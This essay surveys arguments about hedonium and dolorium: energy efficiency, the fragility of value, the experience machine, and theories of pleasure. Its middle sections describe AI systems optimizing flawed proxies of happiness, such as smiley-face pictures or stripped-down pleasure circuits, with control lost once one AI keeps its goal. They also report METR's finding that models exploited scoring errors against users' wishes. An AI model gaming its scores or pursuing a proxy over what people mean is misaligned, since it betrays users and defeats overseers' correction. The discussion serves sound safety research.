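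A civilization could also get far more pleasure from each unit of energy. Shulman expects very efficient computers to run emulations, which are working software copies of animal nervous systems, on much less energy than the originals use. Programmers could then streamline the software, keeping only the features that maximize pleasure. A brain spends energy on balance, digestion and recognizing faces, and a program built for pleasure might need none of these. To use invented numbers, if emulation cut the energy needed by a factor of 1,000 and streamlining cut it by another factor of 100, each joule would produce 100,000 times as much pleasure as in an animal. Nobody knows the real factors.

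Streamlining works just as well for pain, and the result would be dolorium. Shulman argues that if a civilization settled the galaxy and put even a modest share of its resources into hedonium or dolorium, these would dominate the total. Life on Earth, and on any planets made to resemble it, would be negligible by comparison, and computers built for other purposes would probably matter little. He therefore approximates the value of settling the galaxy as

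(energy for hedonium × *H*) − (energy for dolorium × *D*),

where *H* is the pleasure that hedonium produces per joule and *D* is the pain that dolorium produces per joule. Suppose a civilization has 100 units of energy and is expected to use 2 for hedonium and 1 for dolorium. If *H* and *D* are both 10, the expected total is 20 − 10 = 10. If *D* is 30, it is 20 − 30 = −10, and settling the galaxy makes things worse even though the civilization makes twice as much hedonium as dolorium.

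Shulman assumes by default that *H* and *D* are equal. Pleasure and pain may both need connections to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, which should take similar resources in either case. He admits that people find extreme pain easier to imagine than extreme pleasure, but he thinks evolution explains this. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single mating adds at most a few, so it makes sense for injury to hurt more than sex pleases. Hedonium doesn't have to guide an animal's behavior, so its designers could set its pleasure to the maximum. If Shulman is right, the future looks good to this kind of utilitarian as long as civilizations make moderately more hedonium than dolorium. Weak benevolence, or a few individuals who want hedonium for themselves, might be enough for that.

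In the comments on Shulman's essay, a reader named Gwern argued that pain should be easier to produce because there are far more ways for a body to be broken than healthy. Stimulating a nerve in the hand can cause agony, whereas pleasure is hard to induce. The reply was that evolution tied pain to damage because damage is easy to detect at a particular spot, and that artificial minds needn't work this way. This answer is reasonable, but it only removes one reason to think *D* is larger and doesn't show that the two are equal.

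Another commenter, Hedonic Treader, questioned whether either substance would exist in large amounts, because beings that spend their resources on bliss would tend to lose out to beings that spend them on reproduction. The commenter also suspected that hedonium and dolorium would appear together. If a powerful group wanted hedonium, its rivals could threaten to make dolorium unless the group gave up some of its territory. This threat wouldn't work on groups that cared about neither. Someone replied by asking whether threats of extreme pain would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. If they were, a future with more supporters of hedonium could also contain more dolorium.

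### Knutsson's reply

Simon Knutsson (2017), a philosopher who writes about suffering, accepts Shulman's point that it may be possible to create beings that feel more pleasure and pain than any human. His main objection is that nobody has explained what *H* and *D* are amounts of. He compares the question with asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon" and ask which takes less energy to produce, but nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one of either.

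It is unclear whether pleasure and pain come in quantities that can be added and subtracted at all, so better instruments wouldn't solve this problem. One proposed unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure or pain that a subject can detect. Knutsson points out that this is vague even for people, and much more so for fish or for computers that don't yet exist. It may also measure the wrong thing. Engineers could build a device that registers an enormous number of tiny differences without seeming to suffer badly, and some people would feel that the count didn't reflect how much it suffered. *H* and *D* might therefore be equal in one unit but unequal in another, perhaps the one that matters morally.

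Rawlette cites research by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated various physical and mental pleasures and displeasures on a single scale. Their later choices tended to produce the highest sum of those ratings, which suggests that human pleasures and pains are comparable enough to trade against one another. But this research doesn't provide a unit for measuring hedonium, since a streamlined program may make no choices and give no ratings.

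The strength of the objection depends on what the supporter is trying to show. A supporter who claims that a future containing both hedonium and dolorium is good overall has to compare pleasure with pain. One who is only choosing which kind of hedonium to make can ignore pain, but still has to compare amounts of pleasure in very different systems.

Knutsson adds that *H* and *D* leave out the resources needed to make the hardware and software. Even if finished hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient, one might be much easier to build. A large one-time design effort would matter little to a civilization with the resources of a galaxy, but needing extra resources to manufacture each device would matter at any scale.

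He separates the amount of pleasure, which hedonium maximizes, from its intensity. *H* and *D* could be equal even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the greatest possible pleasure, since the totals might be the same. Equal energy-efficiency would then do little to reassure someone who thinks that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering.

Knutsson also discusses the difference between traditional and negative utilitarians, whom Shulman proposed to distinguish by how much hedonium they would want in exchange for a given amount of dolorium. Usually, the distinction is that traditional hedonistic utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of pleasure and pain, while weak negative utilitarians count both but give pain more weight. Suppose two people refuse a bargain that uses three joules for hedonium and one for dolorium. One thinks pain matters five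 times as much as pleasure. The other gives them equal weight but thinks dolorium produces five times as much pain per joule as hedonium produces pleasure. Both refuse the same bargain, but only the first is a negative utilitarian. In the comments on his essay, Shulman said that he too wanted to separate the factual question from the moral one. He added that someone who had experienced both extreme pleasure and extreme pain would probably be less inclined to give pain priority.

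### Whether hedonium would be empty

Hedonium could feel wonderful even if it looked dull from the outside, just as a person who looks dull asleep can be having a wonderful dream. This is a good answer to the many people who find the idea of a universe of identical blissful devices empty, if they mean that it would feel empty. Carlsmith objects to the picture of a drugged laboratory rat and writes that optimal pleasure, to anyone who could experience it, would be "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love". He thinks it would go far beyond even this, and that casual scorn for it is foolish.

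*Low-Dose Ibogaine for Hedonic Tone Augmentation*, a post on the website Qualia Computing, includes a similar argument based on sexual pleasure. People rarely complain that it lasts too long or happens too often. If a far more intense pleasure could continue indefinitely, the argument goes, it is hard to see why anyone would want it to stop. One reader of *What I did in the hedonium shockwave* answered the complaint that such bliss would have no meaning by arguing that the sense of meaning is an emotion like any other, so engineers who could produce bliss directly could also produce a feeling of profound meaning.

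Carlsmith nevertheless says he is not a hedonist. One can accept his description of the experience and still call hedonium empty in another sense, because a device may feel all the joy of love without loving anyone. His defence shows that hedonism's critics shouldn't underrate pleasure, but it doesn't show that pleasure is all that matters.

His description is also in tension with the argument from efficiency, because he describes the most sublime pleasure possible, while a utilitarian wants the greatest total. If intense pleasure takes disproportionately more energy, as in Trammell's model, the best use of the universe might be a vast number of experiences no better than a pleasant afternoon. Supporters could still say that the total was higher, but they could no longer answer the charge of emptiness by saying how magnificent each experience would be.

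### Who accepts the conclusion

Most of the philosophers and researchers who supply parts of this argument don't endorse all of it. Bostrom's estimate concerns worthwhile lives of any kind. Shulman describes how the future would look to hedonistic utilitarians without saying that he is one. Pearce derives the shockwave from classical utilitarianism but recommends something else for the foreseeable future. Rawlette comes closer, since she defends a form of utilitarianism on which everyone ought to promote the greatest balance of good experience over bad. If engineered matter could produce pleasure as efficiently as Shulman supposes, her view would seem to favour making such matter.

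Open endorsements of hedonium come mainly from forum posts and comments. *Hedonium is AI alignment* recommends it as the goal for advanced AI. *Artificial Utility Monsters as Effective Altruism* more cautiously considers a charitable project to create utility monsters, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for beings that get far more happiness out of resources than anyone else does. The post acknowledges that even self-described utilitarians value more than one thing. One reader of *What I did in the hedonium shockwave* would welcome hedonium even at the cost of their own existence, because there is so much intense suffering on Earth, but thinks nobody should start a shockwave, since nobody could know beforehand that it would work.

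The most direct appeal is an EA Forum post, *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*. The poster says the proposal isn't meant to make utilitarianism look absurd. The poster argues that a hedonium shockwave would be the best possible outcome for intelligent life, so even slightly increasing its probability would do more good than almost any other project, although the technology may be centuries or millennia away. The poster suggests that the shockwave could spare solar systems that contain life, to make the idea less frightening, and asks how to persuade others to take up the cause.

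The commenters who replied were polite but mostly unpersuaded. One wanted a lot of matter to become art, culture and diverse conscious beings, and objected to giving 99.9999 percent of the universe to people who wanted only hedonium. Another said that converting nearly everything was a bad idea for anyone not extraordinarily confident in their ethical views, and recommended what the philosopher William MacAskill calls the long reflection, a period in which a secure civilization debates what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. Waiting would waste a great deal of energy if hedonium turned out to be best, but that would be a small loss to accept to avoid a permanent mistake.

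One piece of practical advice was that even someone who considers hedonium the most important goal should work on human survival and better spaceflight, because research on hedonium would gain little from starting centuries early. Bostrom's comparison of risk and delay supports this. If reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, a committed supporter of hedonium has almost the same priorities today as anyone else who wants humanity to have a long future.

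## The case that hedonium would be a lost future

Critics of hedonium claim that a universe filled with it would be a terrible waste, even if every device in it felt wonderful. They also predict that a powerful machine with a carelessly chosen goal might make hedonium, or something worse, by mistake. Neither view implies the other. A supporter of hedonium can accept the prediction and welcome the outcome, and someone horrified by hedonium can think that competent engineers would never make the mistake.

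### How a machine could make it by mistake

Suppose a company builds an extremely capable AI and tells it to maximize happiness. Happiness is vague, so the AI needs a definition it can measure, such as the number of smiling faces or the activity of the brain circuits that produce pleasure. While the AI is weak, almost any such definition works well, because the easiest ways for it to make people smile are curing diseases and telling better jokes. Once it can rearrange matter as it likes, the most efficient way to raise its score on that definition may no longer involve people at all. It then removes whatever uses resources without raising the score.

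Suppose the machine's measure counts only activity in reward circuits, and one set of circuits runs on 0.1 watts. If each set also had a memory that used another 0.1 watts, the same power would run half as many sets and the score would halve, so the machine would have a reason to leave memory out even if its measure didn't penalize memory.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness their goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In a reply that Yudkowsky reproduces in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard said that the pictures would certainly not fool the machines, because they would recognize happiness more accurately than people do. This reply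 assumes that a machine's goal improves along with its powers of recognition. But a machine can learn to tell a person from a picture while still pursuing a goal that counts both, and it would then make the pictures knowing what they were.

Bostrom's pleasure-maximizing AI has a better goal than counting smiles, because it aims at pleasure itself, but it still discards most of the mind. In the passage collected on the quotation page *Hedonium*, the AI might simulate only reward circuitry and omit memory, sensory perception, language and executive function (planning and self-control). It might also simulate minds coarsely, ignoring the finer workings of neurons, or replace frequent computations with a lookup table, a stored list of answers. Several minds might share most of the machinery they run on. Each shortcut lets the AI produce more pleasure from the same resources, if its definition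 of pleasure is correct.

If the definition of pleasure is slightly wrong, the universe might contain no pleasure at all. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares this outcome to photocopying a smiley-face sticker trillions of times and pasting the copies across the galaxies. Hedonists therefore have as much reason as anyone to worry about a machine that maximizes a flawed definition of pleasure.

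### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky thinks the problem goes well beyond definitions of happiness, because human values are too complex for any short list of rules to capture. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* expresses this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could generate a given thing. A related claim, the fragility of value, is that leaving one component out of a specification of human values can lose most of what makes a future good. LessWrong compares this to a phone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend. An older version of the entry says that a badly built AI might turn people into "blobs of perpetual orgasm".

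In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, along with the standards people use to revise it. He thinks a future without this inheritance would probably be dull rather than strange. He doesn't object to a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he couldn't understand.

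His best-known example concerns boredom, which he defines as the desire not to do the same thing over and over. In the example, a mind has almost all of human morality, including care for love, knowledge, freedom and beauty, but its designers left out boredom. It finds the best experience it can create and replays it until the end of time, throughout all the space it can reach. That experience might be excellent, such as the afternoon on which a scientist finally understands a problem after years of work. Every value except novelty could be fully present in it, but the mind would never go on to create a different experience.

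Yudkowsky thinks that most possible maximizers would not get tired of repeating one optimal pattern. They would explore, trying new options to learn how good they are, for as long as that was useful, and then exploit the best option they had found. Suppose someone will eat out 1,000 times in a city with 20 restaurants and wants only to maximize total enjoyment. If enjoyment never fades with repetition, they might spend 100 meals finding the best dish in the city and eat it at the other 900. A real diner would want a change long before the last meal, which Yudkowsky attributes to a steady appetite for novelty that evolution gave people and that most maximizers would lack.

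A maximizer needs curiosity for as long as there is something useful to learn, but the things it makes need not be varied. This answers some readers' objection that any intelligent agent needs boredom, because an agent that always repeats itself will never discover better science or technology. A machine that makes hedonium could run inventive laboratories and still use each discovery to improve a single device. Once there was nothing useful left to discover, it could turn the laboratories into hedonium too.

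Yudkowsky thinks some repetition is fine. *In Praise of Boredom* notes that people don't want to get bored with breathing, even though they repeat the same motions for decades. He would put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of values whose loss would do the most harm. *Value is Fragile* also gives an example of a future without consciousness, in which a machine makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a machine is possible. He also imagines a mind that enjoys the feeling of having made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things.

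The boredom example is an objection to repetition, though it is often used against hedonism. The mind in the example isn't a hedonist, and the experience it replays may be full of knowledge and affection. A hedonist who wanted a varied universe could share Yudkowsky's reaction, while someone who values friendship as well as pleasure could reject that reaction and be content with copies of one wonderful community.

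In 2026, Forethought's William MacAskill asked readers who don't mind a uniform universe to imagine choosing between a very long life with many kinds of wonderful experience and one that repeats their single best moment. He expects many people to choose variety even if the repetition would never bore them. Such a preference is some evidence that people want variety for its own sake. It doesn't show that a universe needs variety across different lives, since the beings in hedonium wouldn't be giving up anything they had planned to do. Even if people do want a varied universe, it's a further question whether this means that value doesn't add up across places.

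### How much one omission costs

The phone number analogy illustrates fragility but doesn't show that value is fragile, which depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose a civilization divides 100 units of resources between happiness and variety, and the value of its future is the product of the two amounts. The best plan puts 50 into each, for a value of 2,500. A machine whose designers forgot variety puts all 100 into happiness, for a value of zero.

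Now suppose value is √*h* + √*v*, where *h* is the amount spent on happiness and *v* the amount spent on variety. An even split is still best and is worth about 14.1. The same machine that leaves out variety again spends everything on happiness and gets 10, about 71 percent of the maximum. The omission that destroys the future in the previous case makes it considerably worse in this one.

Getting the weights slightly wrong is a much smaller mistake than leaving something out. Under the first rule, a machine that gave happiness a little too much weight and split the resources 60 to 40 would get 2,400, or 96 percent of the maximum. Yudkowsky says only that some omissions would ruin everything. To decide whether an omission is ruinous, we have to ask how good the resulting future would be, and for hedonium that again depends on whether pleasure is the only good.

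### Pleasure and what it is about

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky describes meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them. When Stock replied that they would be much more fun than doing the science, Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

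He doesn't deny that people usually enjoy what they value, but he points out that an action can have several effects that matter. If he takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post, it reduces his pain and helps him keep writing, and he may care about both. To show that all value reduces to happiness, one would have to show that no other effect ever matters, which is much harder than showing that happiness always matters. He also argues that if people cared only about their own pleasant feelings, it would be hard to explain how they could care about anyone else's happiness. A hedonist could reply that this is an objection to selfishness, since utilitarians care about everyone's pleasure.

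Yudkowsky himself gives feelings an essential role. He wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room nobody ever entered. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. On this view, neither the pills, which supply only the joy, nor an unconscious machine that made discoveries would provide that full value.

Robert Nozick gave the classic version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, and suggested three reasons. People want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person,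 and someone in the tank isn't brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

The objections to Nozick's experience machine apply to hedonium to different degrees. The machine seems wrong partly because its users are deceived about their own lives. A device that feels only bliss has no beliefs, so it isn't being deceived. But hedonium is worse in another way, because someone in the machine at least seems to have friends and projects. Someone might therefore be willing to enter the machine and still think that a universe of hedonium would be empty.

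Roger Crisp's example of Haydn and the oyster is closer to hedonium. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will live to 77, write magnificent music and enjoy success and good company. Or it can choose that of an oyster, which will feel only mild pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, the angel in charge offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

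If pleasure simply adds up over time, an oyster that lives long enough must have a better life than Haydn. Suppose Haydn enjoys 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster enjoys 1. Haydn's lifetime total is 77,000 units, which the oyster surpasses if it lives for 80,000 years. Few people would choose the oyster's life, however long it lasted. Supporters of hedonium might object that it would be intensely blissful, but if intensity takes as many resources as it does in Trammell's model, hedonium would be quite like the oyster.

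### When pleasure stops tracking happy lives

Utilitarians who think about the far future often picture enormous numbers of happy people. At present, anyone who wants to increase pleasure has to improve the life of some person or animal, so pursuing pleasure leads to better lives. Technology that produced pleasure directly could break that link. Engineers might simulate only the two seconds in which a runner crosses the finish line and repeat them in a loop. The runner would never need to have trained, and simulating the years of training would use far more resources for a little more pleasure.

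Companionship might disappear for a similar reason. In a simulated village of 100 people who all know one another, each mind needs some model of each of the other 99, or 9,900 models in all, while 100 hermits need none. Unless companionship added enough pleasure to justify the resources these models use, a maximizer would build hermits, and it could design them never to feel lonely.

A hedonist might answer that pleasure requires consciousness, and consciousness may require much of what we find in a human life. In that case, the loop and the hermits might not work, and maximizing pleasure would lead to good lives after all. But anyone who would be disappointed if they did work already thinks that something besides pleasure matters, whatever the facts about consciousness turn out to be. Similarly, if teachers found that their exams rewarded guessing, it wouldn't be enough that good guessers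 are usually well educated, because the teachers care about education and were using the exams to measure it.

Committed hedonists can accept this reasoning and say that they wouldn't be disappointed. But they can't rely on the appeal of happy families and flourishing cities when they describe the future they want, because their theory doesn't imply that it would contain either.

### What hedonists say in reply

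Hedonists can explain why people refuse the experience machine without conceding that anything other than pleasure is good. People may worry that the machine will break down, or that their families will miss them. They may have learned to value truth and achievement because these usually lead to pleasure, and still value them in an imaginary case where they don't. Or they may prefer what they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias.

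Felipe De Brigard tested the last explanation in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He reversed the choice by asking students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along and could stay or return to reality. Of the students told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay, as did 50 percent of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

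If people cared about reality as much as Nozick supposed, more of them should have left. But the results don't support hedonism very strongly either. In the group that knew nothing about their real lives, just over half gave up a familiar life for an unknown one, and many of them presumably did so because it was real. De Brigard also tested only small groups of students, so the difference between 46 and 50 percent means little.

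Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the status quo from the thought experiment. In a version close to Nozick's, 84 percent of participants refused to connect to the machine. Weijers then described a stranger who had spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and who had had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Asked to ignore the effects on anyone else, 55 percent chose the machine as the best life for the stranger from then on.

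The device itself, with its tank and electrodes, evidently also puts off some people who object less to artificial pleasure. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study*, found that 29 percent of participants would plug into the machine, while 53 percent would take a pill with a similar effect on their experiences.

Together, these experiments make it hard to treat the experience machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism. They don't make hedonism likely, though, because a hedonist has to show that contact with reality adds nothing to a life. Critics only have to show that it adds something, and can agree that many people would reasonably trade some reality for a great deal of pleasure. A critic could therefore enter the machine if it offered enough pleasure, and a hedonist could refuse it for the sake of others. Only Weijers's question about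 the stranger is close to being about what makes a life go well, and the answers to it divided almost evenly.

Some hedonists answer the oyster example with John Stuart Mill's view that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who know both kinds wouldn't give up a higher pleasure for any amount of a lower one. On this view, an oyster's life could never match Haydn's, however long it lasted. This answer creates a difficulty for supporters of hedonium. If no amount of simple bliss can equal the pleasure of composing a symphony, the best pattern to copy may need most of a composer's mind, which a small device using few resources couldn't provide. The universe would still consist of copies, but each would be much more like a person.

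### Whether a good goal is hard to specify

Even if the critics are right that hedonium would be a great loss, a machine might be unlikely to produce it by accident. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) suggests that value may not be fragile in the way Yudkowsky fears. In the imagined disasters, someone writes down a list of values and forgets one, such as boredom, but modern AI systems learn from examples instead. As *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* explains her analogy, image generators learned to make faces without being given a written definition of a face, and they don't leave out the nose. A system that learned human values from an enormous number of examples might be similarly unlikely to leave out boredom.

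One objection is that generating a face and maximizing a score are different tasks. An image generator produces typical faces, close to the ones in its training data. When engineers search for the image that gets the highest score from a program that rates how facelike images are, they often get something that looks nothing like a face. A machine that maximized a learned measure of value might likewise find some arrangement of matter that scored higher than any good future, because the measure had not been trained to score such arrangements correctly.

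Suppose a machine scores every possible future and picks the one with the highest score. If the best future is worth 100 and every score is within 5 points of the true value, the best future scores at least 95. The machine's choice must score at least as high, so it is truly worth at least 90. Small errors therefore lead to small losses, even for a relentless maximizer. But suppose the scores are perfect except for a universe of hedonium, which is worth 2 and scores 101. The machine will then choose hedonium. Grace's analogy suggests that learned values would be accurate in ordinary cases, but the danger comes from a rare and extreme case.

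The risk also depends on whether anyone can correct the AI. If a single AI takes control quickly and keeps its first goal forever, one bad error is enough to lose the future. If many systems share the work, and people keep inspecting and replacing them, people would presumably notice if one started converting its surroundings into hedonium. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* predicts that an AI that improves itself explosively will become a maximizer, but suggests that an economy of many systems that are less single-minded might reward reliability and keep them that way.

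Developers have moved away from one-line goals. They train large language models on a vast amount of human writing, and some add written principles. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026), for example, describes many considerations for a model to weigh, including people's autonomy as well as their wellbeing. The training text also includes a good deal of discussion of hedonium, most of it unfavourable. A model trained this way has therefore probably learned that people want more from the future than bliss.

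A system can know this without acting on it. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models sometimes exploited errors in the programs that scored their work instead of solving the problems they were given. When METR asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them. This is a tiny example of the gap between knowing and acting that Hibbard overlooked in his reply to Yudkowsky. It shows that training on human writing doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue what people mean rather than what earns a high score, though not that such a system would try to maximize anything across a galaxy.

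MacAskill gives a different response to Grace, who thinks it shouldn't be too hard to specify a future much better than one endlessly repeated experience. He argues that if the Saturation View is roughly right, the best futures are a very narrow target. Even a future full of joyful and very diverse lives might achieve only a small fraction of the value possible if all those lives descended from human ones and none were alien or artificial.

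MacAskill's argument supports a weaker kind of fragility than Yudkowsky's. A joyful, diverse human future that reached 5 percent of the possible value would be a serious loss by MacAskill's standard, but nobody living in it would call it worthless, and it would not resemble replaying one experience forever. The argument also assumes a theory on which variety matters a lot. Grace could accept all of it and still be right that a machine with imperfect goals needn't produce anything as bleak as Yudkowsky's example.

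A narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares a good future to flight. Almost no arrangement of an aeroplane's materials can fly, but aeroplanes fly because engineers design them to. Whether a civilization reaches a good future depends on whether the people with power would come to understand what makes a future good, and care enough to aim for it. A civilization that tried, and had time to correct its mistakes, might succeed even though one that chose its future at random would almost certainly fail.

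All of these replies concern accidents, so they don't address people who want hedonium. If committed hedonists built a machine with exactly the goal they intended, it could still fill the universe with hedonium. The only reasons to call that a mistake would then be the arguments about value.

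## Whether pleasure can exist without the rest of a mind

The minimum size of a piece of hedonium depends on how much of a mind pleasure requires. Shulman's streamlined minds and Bostrom's stripped-down ones are possible only if engineers can discard most of a brain and keep the pleasure. If they can't, each piece needs perception, memory or desires of its own, and takes more energy to run. It would also be more like a life, which would weaken the complaint that hedonium leaves out everything except pleasure.

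The extra machinery of a whole mind might lower total pleasure less than one would expect. In the simple model of Trammell's argument, if an experience needs *f* units of energy for basic machinery, the best intensity is √*f*, and each unit of energy then produces 1/(2√*f*) units of pleasure. Suppose a bare pleasure circuit needs 0.01 units for machinery and a whole mind needs 20, or 2,000 times as much. The best intensity rises from 0.1 to about 4.5, and pleasure per unit of energy falls from 5 to about 0.11, a factor of about 45. If the intensity stayed at 0.1, pleasure per unit of energy would fall by a factor of about 1,000. The loss is smaller at the best intensity because the maximizer makes fewer minds and puts more pleasure into each.

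### Pleasure as a dimension of experience

Eating ice cream, being loved and reading a detective story are all pleasant, but they feel very different, and it is hard to say what they have in common. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite ends of a dimension along which experiences vary, much as sounds as different as birdsong and a symphony vary in loudness.

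On Moen's theory, a tile of pure pleasure with no other felt quality is impossible, just as loudness is impossible without a sound. But one faint quality, such as warmth or a patch of blue, might be enough. The theory doesn't require the tile to remember earlier warmth or to want the warmth to continue. The smallest tile the theory allows is whatever can have a single simple experience, and we would also need a theory of consciousness to find out how big that is.

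The repeated pattern would have to be larger if simple experiences can't be very pleasant. Moen doubts that every kind of experience can have every hedonic tone, and isn't sure that the feeling of being burned could ever be pleasant. Perhaps plain warmth can be only mildly pleasant, and the greatest bliss needs something as rich as love. But a single note can be as loud as an orchestra, so if pleasantness works like loudness, a simple experience could be as pleasant as a rich one.

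The evidence for the theory comes mostly from introspection. Someone who jams a finger seems to feel one thing, a pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation followed by a general drop in mood. Someone who eats chocolate while pinching a finger can feel mild pleasure and mild pain at once, in different places. Moen uses these examples to argue against the idea that the brain has a separate inner gauge of pleasure, which engineers might have hoped to remove and copy. The examples are weaker evidence for the claim that all pleasures share a dimension, and other philosophers who examine their own experience say they can't find one. Moen also leaves open what makes some experiences pleasant and others not, which a builder of hedonium would need to know.

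Moen adds a speculative argument from biology. Consciousness could help an organism survive only by guiding its behavior, so pleasure and pain may be as old as consciousness itself, and very simple nervous systems may have them. This suggests that a small tile might be able to feel pleasure. However, the argument also ties the origin of pleasure to creatures that act, unlike a tile.

### Pleasure as wanting a sensation

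Chris Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, thinks that pleasant sensations are alike in that the people who feel them want to be feeling them. On his final definition, a sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if its subject desires, at that time, "intrinsically and *de re*", that it be occurring. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. A person who cleans a wound with rubbing alcohol may want the sting, but only as a sign that the alcohol is working, so the sting isn't a pleasure. A *de re* desire is about the particular sensation the person is having. Someone who longed for the taste of a childhood cereal may find it sickly, and so not want the taste they are having even though they wanted a taste of that kind.

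The smallest tile therefore contains a sensation, a subject directly acquainted with it, and a desire for it. This is more than Moen requires but much less than a person has. Heathwood uses "desire" to mean simply favouring something, and he thinks rats have both desires and pleasures. A being that heard a hum and favoured hearing it would be enough, even if it had no plans or hopes.

Derek Parfit held a similar view and added that pleasures are greater the more their subjects want them. On this view, designers could increase pleasure by strengthening the desire without changing the sensation. The most efficient hedonium might be trillions of tiny listeners hearing a dull hum, each wanting it as intensely as possible. This example illustrates the complaint of the philosopher T. L. S. Sprigge, whom Moen quotes, that desire theories give "a strikingly joyless picture of pleasure".

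Moen argues that theories that explain pleasure in terms of desire get the explanation backwards. People want pancakes because pancakes taste good, and this couldn't be the reason if tasting good just meant that people wanted the taste. He also thinks someone can feel a mild pleasure without wanting it to continue. This second objection doesn't quite apply to Heathwood's theory, which requires only that people favour the sensation while they have it.

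Fred Feldman imagines a harder case, in which a researcher studying dizziness gradually comes to want the feeling for its own sake, although it may remain unpleasant. Heathwood replies that someone who favours a feeling for itself must be attracted to it and like it, and that liking it means finding it pleasant. The fact that his mother can't bear vindaloo doesn't show that he doesn't enjoy it. This reply is reasonable for a person, who can tell us that they like the feeling, but it is less helpful for a tile. Even if engineers built a device with a state that worked like favouring a signal, we still wouldn't know whether the device felt the signal.

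The definition also covers only sensory pleasure. Heathwood points out that he can be pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series while feeling no pleasant sensations. To be pleased about a victory, a being must be able to think about it. If pleasures of this kind help make the universe good, at least some tiles need thoughts, and probably a lot of knowledge about the world.

### Pleasure as symmetry

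Michael Johnson's *Principia Qualia* (2016) proposes a theory on which pleasure might need neither desires nor thoughts. It assumes that each conscious experience has a corresponding mathematical object that exactly describes how it feels, and proposes that the more symmetrical the object is, the more pleasant the experience. Johnson co-founded the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), whose *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents this idea as a law of nature for every conscious system, including those nothing like a brain.

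If this were true, engineers could in principle calculate the best tile. It would be the smallest conscious system that could have a highly symmetrical experience, whether or not it resembled any animal. Johnson builds on integrated information theory, which measures how conscious a system is by a number called Φ (phi), roughly the information in the whole beyond what its parts contain separately. But he recognizes that maximizing symmetry makes Φ fall very rapidly, as Jessica Taylor notes in *a review of principia qualia*.

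In an invented model, symmetry *s* runs from 0 to 1, the degree of consciousness is 1 − *s*, and the amount of pleasure is *s*(1 − *s*). A perfectly symmetrical system then has no pleasure, because it isn't conscious, and pleasure is greatest at *s* = 0.5. Each copy of the pattern would therefore need some internal complexity, and a completely homogeneous substance would be worthless.

The theory is the least well supported of the three. Johnson cites suggestive facts about music: dissonance is unpleasant, and hearing two favourite songs at once feels worse than hearing one. He admits that scientists are far from having the theory and data to test the idea directly, so he proposes an indirect test, which is to stimulate the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, with magnetic pulses. Pulses at 1, 2 and 4 hertz, and at further frequencies in simple ratios, should feel much better than pulses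 at slightly mistuned frequencies such as 1.01, 2.01 and 3.98. Even a clear success might show only that symmetry often triggers pleasure in human brains, as one of his readers suggested, and not that symmetry is pleasure.

Taylor objects that if physical symmetry were used as a proxy for symmetry of experience, uniform rocks would count as happy. QRI can reply that the law applies only to conscious systems. But to apply it, researchers would have to know which physical systems are conscious and where one ends and the next begins. QRI lists both among the problems to solve first.

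### Symbols that refer to nothing

Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that the smallest unit of hedonium might have to be more complex than a human mind. He starts with the crudest possible hedonium, a program that sets a variable called "My_happiness" to its maximum and repeatedly outputs that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same output would mean that the program had ultimate suffering, although nothing in the program had changed. Making trillions of copies of the program would only duplicate the label.

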